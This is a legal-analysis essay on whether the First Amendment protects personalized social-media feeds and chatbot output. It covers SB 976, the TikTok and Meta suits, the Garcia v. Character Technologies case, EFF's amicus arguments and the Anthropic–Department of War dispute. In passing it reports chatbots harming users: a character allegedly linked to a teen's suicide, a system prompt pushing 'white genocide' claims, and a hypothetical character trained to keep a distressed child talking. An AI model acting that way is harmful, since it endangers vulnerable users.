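EFF argued that age checks would force adults to give up their anonymity and expose sensitive data to theft. Some might lose access altogether, since about 15 million adult US citizens have no driver's license and 2.6 million have no government photo ID. The Ninth Circuit found this challenge premature because California had not yet written its rules for checking ages. In July 2025, another *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Freedom to Read Foundation* (Greene, Mackey and Armstrong, 2025) opposed HB 18, a Texas law on children's use of social media, with similar arguments about minors' access and age checks.

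### The companies try again

Meta, YouTube and TikTok filed their own suits on November 13, 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized feed ban* (2025). This time Davila had evidence about each feed. On August 5, 2026, he again refused to block the restrictions, finding that no company had shown that its personalized feed is likely to be expressive.

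Each company said that its feed conveys a message like "we think you will find this content interesting." Davila answered that the companies leave the choice of content to an algorithm. A feed can fill with cat videos without the company's leaders having decided that cats are good, whereas a company that bans hate speech has judged that hate speech is bad. He accepted that such moderation is protected, and found that SB 976 does not interfere with it.

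The companies replied that moderation and personalization are too intertwined to separate. Davila disagreed, citing their own descriptions, in which the standards determine what is eligible before the software predicts what a user will like. The invented example partly supports him, because a court can tell a penalty apart from the prediction even when the penalty is part of the final score.

Judge Davila also denied that a little moderation makes a whole feed expressive, which conflicts with Judge Hinkle's ruling in the Florida case. The outcomes are compatible because only Florida's law restricts how platforms apply their standards. But Hinkle would treat the mixed feed as speech and then ask whether the state has a good enough reason to regulate it, while under Davila's approach California does not have to give a First Amendment justification.

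Hinkle's approach seems closer to *Moody*, since Kagan called the main feeds expressive even though they rank posts mostly by user behavior. Davila's best response is that Kagan was discussing the platforms' moderation choices within those feeds, and no state had asked her to consider a law that leaves those choices alone.

Davila was less persuasive about users' right to receive information. The companies relied, as EFF had, on *United States v. Playboy* (2000), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that led many cable operators to show sexual programming only at night. Davila distinguished that case because nobody disputed that the programming was protected speech, and because minors in California can still search for posts. But the posts in a feed are mostly protected speech too, whoever ranks them. Search also doesn't solve the problem EFF raised of the book a reader has never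 heard of. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights, Users' Interests* (2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Clay Calvert criticized the order as a blow both to platforms' speech rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

Davila noted that further evidence could change the result. Later in August, he refused to suspend the restrictions during the companies' appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). The companies then asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend them. California responded in early October, arguing that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

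### Is maximizing engagement an editorial choice?

The law professors Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, whom Zhao quotes, think the number of feeds that footnote 5 describes is "probably close to nil", because virtually every platform moderates. The evidence in California supports them, since all three companies filter their pools of content under written standards. None of their systems as a whole therefore responds solely to users' behavior. But this does not settle whether a state may regulate the prediction step by itself.

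Jack Balkin, another law professor, argues that algorithms maximize engagement because people programmed them to, and that this serves human goals in making an expressive product. Davila rejected a version of this argument because, in his view, a company that tells software to find whatever will hold a user's attention has not chosen what to convey. He quoted EPIC, which had told him that the companies' systems are "designed to evaluate users, not messages".

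Zhao replies that Balkin's argument proves too much. If "this is relevant to you" counts as a message, a company could claim that a chronological feed carries it too. People also set the goals of most machines, so a human goal can't be enough to make a machine's output count as expression.

Cable operators are a harder case for Zhao. As law professor Stuart Benjamin pointed out, they also choose channels partly by guessing what customers want, and the Supreme Court protected their choices. Zhao answers that a person who picks a popular channel can't help judging its subject and quality, while TikTok's software, as Illinois describes it, never receives any information about a video's content. He would therefore ask whether a system ranks videos by their own features.

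That test is clear, but it may not identify expression very well. A platform could pass it by labeling cat videos for its software, even if the software used the labels only to predict who would watch them. The ranking would convey no more of the company's views than before. Software given only viewing histories can still learn to group cat videos together, because the same people tend to watch them. Davila's question, whether the company made a judgment about the content, is harder to answer but closer to what *Moody* protects.

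### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In October 2024, Illinois and thirteen other jurisdictions sued TikTok under consumer-protection and other laws. Zhao counts at least ten attorneys general who have defeated TikTok's motions to dismiss. A judge ruling on such a motion assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim.

Three of the rulings rely on the question *Moody* left open. In May 2025, a New York judge reasoned that the state was suing over the user's editorial choices rather than TikTok's. Two weeks later, an Illinois judge wrote that *Moody* had "explicitly excluded the type of claim" before him. In August, a North Carolina judge found that a reasonable person could see the feed as reflecting the user's choices and not the company's creative expression.

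These judges addressed whether the feed is speech, but only on the states' version of the facts. Illinois alleges that TikTok ranks videos solely by interaction history. In California, TikTok offered evidence that its content rules first determine which videos are eligible. If "solely" in footnote 5 refers to the whole system, that evidence could mean the footnote doesn't cover TikTok, but if it refers only to the ranking step, the states can still make their argument.

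Other judges avoided the issue. Judges in Kentucky, California and Massachusetts allowed claims about TikTok to proceed because the states were challenging the product's design, or its design and marketing, rather than the content of the videos. A South Carolina judge relied on the rule that the First Amendment does not protect knowing misrepresentations in commerce. States can use these theories against features such as endless scroll, or against false claims about safety, even if courts decide that the ranking itself is speech.

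In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Instagram had recommended the accounts of potential child abusers to minors, and held Meta liable for $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective design in a test case brought by a plaintiff who said their platforms had harmed her mental health as a child. Zhao reports no ruling from either trial on whether a recommendation is speech, and a liability verdict does not by itself answer that constitutional question. Not all such claims succeed, and in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

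### What a speech right could cost the platforms

A company that wins First Amendment protection for its feed may weaken its defense under Section 230, which covers only information that someone else provided. If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, a plaintiff can argue that Section 230 doesn't cover it.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, accepted this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court cited *Moody* and held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims based on it.

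Platforms can reasonably answer that publishers choose which of other people's work to present, and Section 230 protects services that publish other people's posts. The choice can therefore be the platform's expression while the video remains someone else's information. EFF's 2022 brief against the Texas law relied on both the First Amendment and Section 230, which makes sense only if the two protections are compatible.

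States face a similar problem. Davila agreed with California that the feeds act as "dumb pipes" for other people's speech, but the more a feed resembles a pipe, the more easily a company can argue that someone else's information caused any harm. Plaintiffs can avoid both difficulties by suing over design. The judge in the Los Angeles case refused a new trial in June 2026 and rejected the Section 230 defense because, in her view, the verdict rested on design features, not content.

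On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that it did not yet have jurisdiction over Meta's appeal in a large group of federal addiction suits. It reasoned that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reported that about 2,400 suits could proceed without a decision on whether Section 230 protects Meta from them.

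## Is chatbot output protected in the same way?

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. *Moody* was about feeds. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case before her. EFF argues that the output often reflects the choices of the people who built or prompted the chatbot, and that users have a right to receive it either way.

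A feed arranges posts that people wrote. Even if a court held that Facebook's ranking is not speech, each post would still be somebody's speech. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is software that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. Its answer may be a sentence that no person has written before and that only the user will read. It is unclear whether that sentence is anyone's speech if it is not the company's.

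### The Garcia lawsuit

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had long used the company's app, Character.AI, on which people converse with AI characters. Garcia alleged that his conversations with a character inspired by *Game of Thrones* had caused his death. The law firm Akin's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), lists claims for products liability, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred it.

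On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim but let most of the claims proceed. According to Legal Newsline, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a large language model are speech. She was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage", so the company could try again with more evidence. Conway cited Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, which questioned whether a decision left to a large language model is any person's expressive choice. Barrett was discussing a model that removes other people's posts, and a model that composes its own sentences seems at least as far from a human decision.

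Conway also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to a news report republished by the Free Speech Center. That finding could help the company only if the chatbots' output was speech, a question she had left open.

A defendant in federal court usually cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss until the case is over, so Character Technologies sought permission to appeal early. Two briefs supported the request on June 23, 2025. One was *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), and the other came from EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another digital-rights group. Conway decided not to allow the early appeal at that time, EFF reported. The case has since reportedly settled, along with similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado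 and Texas, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. A settlement would mean that no higher court reviews her order.

### EFF's chain of human choices

CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) describes a series of expressive acts that begins before the chatbot exists. Developers select the text and images from which the model learns, and often pay people to label that material. If a company wants to block sexual images, its workers may sort training images into sexual and nonsexual. Critics found that tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft rated pictures of women as more sexual than comparable pictures of men. The brief calls such judgments "expressive choices" even when the bias is unconscious. This part of the argument is weak, because a company that doesn't know about a bias in its data has hardly chosen to express it.

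Next, developers hire people to compare the draft model's answers and rate them against a standard the company provides. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. A company could tell raters to reward criticism of abortion and mark down information about how to get one. EFF and CDT compare these instructions to a cable operator's choice of channels, which the Supreme Court has protected even though operators do not control every word their channels carry.

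Many developers also write a model specification, a set of written rules for what the model should and should not say. OpenAI's, for example, bars its models from giving detailed, actionable steps for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This link resembles the content standards in *Moody* more than the others do, because people decided in advance what to exclude and wrote it down.

A system prompt is the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The brief's example is the chatbot on Elon Musk's social media site X, which brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to the brief, programmers had told it to emphasize the subject. If so, the output conveyed a message that particular people wanted to send.

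Users also express themselves through chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot for a polite email to a noisy neighbor is using it as a tool, and the email is the user's own speech. EFF and CDT extend this argument to a journalist to whom Microsoft's chatbot professed secret, destructive desires. They say he had in effect told it to play that part without realizing it, so the output reflected his desire to create speech with that meaning. But the reply astonished him, and it is hard to see how a person expresses something he did not know he was asking for.

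The argument's last step relies on the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political mail. Justice Brennan wrote in his concurrence that there was no need to decide whether the foreign government had a right to send it. EFF and CDT conclude that protection depends on the recipient's right of access, regardless of whether the producer has rights or the information is "inherently 'expressive'".

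The brief cites *Moody* once, together with the *Hurley* parade case, for the point that curating expression is itself speech. It then argues by analogy that building and using chatbots "reflects similar speech interests", without treating *Moody* as having decided the question. The two groups took no position on who should win the lawsuit. They conceded that protecting chatbot output would not determine how strictly courts should review a regulation, or mean that a chatbot could never give rise to liability. EFF added in its own summary that governments may regulate chatbots if they tailor the rules to the harm. It worried that, without any protection, a state could forbid chatbots to write wedding vows for same-sex couples, or make them suppress evidence that the COVID-19 virus leaked from a laboratory.

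### Anthropic and the Department of War

EFF made a broader claim in 2026, during a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in federal court in San Francisco.

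In a joint brief filed in June, FIRE, EFF and three other groups argued that the government had violated the First Amendment in two independent ways, by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements and by trying to override the company's design choices (FIRE, 2026). On the second point, they argued that Claude's safeguards express the values of the people who built it, so an order to remove them is compelled speech. They cited *Moody* for the rule that government may not control a business's "expressive choices", and wrote that it can no more force AI models to operate without technical safeguards than it can force newspapers to print or censor articles on given topics. They also quoted *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit compared algorithms that follow human editorial directions to traditional media but treated AI as an open question.

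This theory fits the facts of the dispute poorly. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the limits on the department's use were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its model. EFF described the demand as one to "rewrite its code", but Anthropic could have given up both restrictions without changing Claude's output. The joint brief's main example is a Claude that picks targets and launches missiles without human intervention, and it is hard to describe a missile launch as something Anthropic is being made to say. The theory would be much stronger against an order to retrain Claude to give more "patriotic" answers.

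On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on its retaliation claim. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the activity was a substantial motive for the response. The protected activity was what the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said about their two red lines, publicly and to the department. The motive was easy to find because the department had complained in its own memorandum that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that the department remains free to choose another supplier.

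She did not rule on Anthropic's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination, and her First Amendment analysis does not cite *Moody*. EFF welcomed the result, but Guariglia (2026), writing for EFF in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, acknowledged that the court had left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech in their own right.

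A month later, on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against Anthropic in a related case and upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). EFF had supported Anthropic in that case too, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its brief. Judge Gregory Katsas found that Hegseth had violated neither the Constitution nor the Supply Chain Security Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, "Not Its Speech".

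That distinction weakens the joint brief's design theory. If a company's limits on the use of its model were expression, punishing the company for keeping them would punish speech. The panel was split, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government's appeal of an earlier order by Lin had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

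### From choosing posts to generating text

Neither *Garcia* nor Lin's ruling settles whether *Moody* extends to generated text, so any answer must be inferred from *Moody*'s reasoning. Kagan protected the main feeds because people at the platforms had adopted standards and used them to decide what to show. Suppose a company writes in its model specification that its chatbot should not take sides on abortion, and a user asks whether abortion is wrong. The company chose to make the answer neutral, but it did not choose the particular sentences, which may differ for the next user who asks.

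*Moody* gives good support for protecting a developer's rules and the answers that carry them out, including refusals. It gives much less support for protecting remarks that no rule addressed, which probably make up most of what a companion character says in a long conversation. Training on human ratings could fall into either category. Raters who apply the company's views about good answers are doing something like enforcing content standards. But if the company trains its model to produce whatever users like best, the result is closer to feeds based only on user behavior, which the Court did not rule on in *Moody*.

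Several scholars would deny protection even where a developer has set rules. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Developers have built a system that can produce almost any statement, including ones they reject, so an answer is poor evidence of what they think. In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose that words are a person's speech only if that person knows what he is saying when he says it. Programmers can't be certain what a machine-learning system will produce, so under this test its output is not their speech.

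EFF and CDT's brief offers a partial answer with the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot written by Joseph Weizenbaum. If a user mentioned "my mother", ELIZA asked about other family members. Weizenbaum wrote that rule, but he could not have known everything ELIZA would say, because it often quoted the user's words. Austin and Levy can reply that he could at least work out ELIZA's response to any given input, which nobody can do for a large language model by reading its rules.

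A better objection is that their test conflicts with Barrett's view that a company's decision to remove certain posts stays protected when software does the deleting. Nobody at the company knows beforehand exactly which posts the software will delete. If the deletions are protected despite that uncertainty, a chatbot's refusal under a written rule should be too. The objection has little force for open-ended conversation, where Salib's argument is strongest.

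TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, also argued in a *Garcia* brief that the output has no human intent or expressive purpose behind it. The clinic drew a parallel with copyright, which does not protect work that no human created. But the two bodies of law cover different things, since the First Amendment protects people who publish facts even though nobody can copyright a fact.

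The argument from listeners is meant to avoid the question of who is speaking. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison reject it in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025). They argue that models have no intentions, that their output is therefore not speech, and that users cannot have a right to receive speech that doesn't exist. *Lamont* only partly answers this, because people wrote the foreign mail in that case. EFF and CDT also cite *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), a case about advertising drug prices, to argue that protection covers the whole process of communication, but on the page they cite, the Court said this about cases "where a speaker exists".

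The precedents could support either view, but the purpose of the right favors EFF. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe uses the answer as they would use a book, to decide what to believe. A government that could dictate the answer would have the same power over that person's thinking whether or not the answer had an author. This reasoning is persuasive against laws that target ideas, but less so against laws aimed at something else, such as fraud or physical danger.

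Only the argument from developers' choices depends on *Moody*, or on the older compilation cases that *Moody* relied on, because it requires showing that setting rules for software can be a form of speech. The right to receive information is decades older than *Moody*, and Kagan did not base her decision on it. Anthropic's retaliation claim did not depend on *Moody* either, since its executives' statements were speech by any definition.

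### Viewpoint bans, AI labels and harmful design

In discussing *Garcia*, EFF raised the possibility of a law that forbids chatbots to criticize the current administration. A developer with its own rules for political answers could challenge such a law under *Moody*, which bars a state from replacing a private speaker's mix of views with one the state prefers, but a developer that had never considered the subject would have a weaker claim. Its users could still object that the government was keeping an idea from them, and people who use chatbots to draft leaflets or speeches could object that the law restricted their own expression. Courts would probably strike the law down, though none of the rulings described here involved one like it.

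A company required to tell users that they are talking to an AI could call the requirement compelled speech, because the government would be making it deliver a message, even if the rest of the chatbot's output had no protection. *Moody*'s account of curation matters little here. Courts would more likely apply the lenient *Zauderer* standard for factual disclosures in commercial speech. A one-line notice is true and imposes little burden. It also doesn't reveal how the company makes editorial decisions, as EFF objected that the explanation rules in Texas and Florida would. The requirement would probably survive if courts accept that a company's chatbot service is commercial speech for this purpose. A rule that interrupted an interactive story every few lines would be harder to defend.

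Of these rules, *Garcia* tested only liability for a harmful design, and only at the pleading stage. Conway allowed the product claims to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. That distinction permits a claim over a missing age check but not a claim that a character should never have discussed suicide. Awarding damages for the latter could lead companies to block the subject even for users looking for help.

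The difficult cases are in between, such as a chatbot character trained to keep a distressed child talking. Under EFF and CDT's argument, the ratings that produced this behavior are among the developer's expressive choices. The company would not be immune, because both groups accept that it may still be liable, and EFF asks only that regulation fit the harm. The argument might even help the plaintiff, because a company that claims a chatbot's words as its own expression will find it harder to deny responsibility for them.
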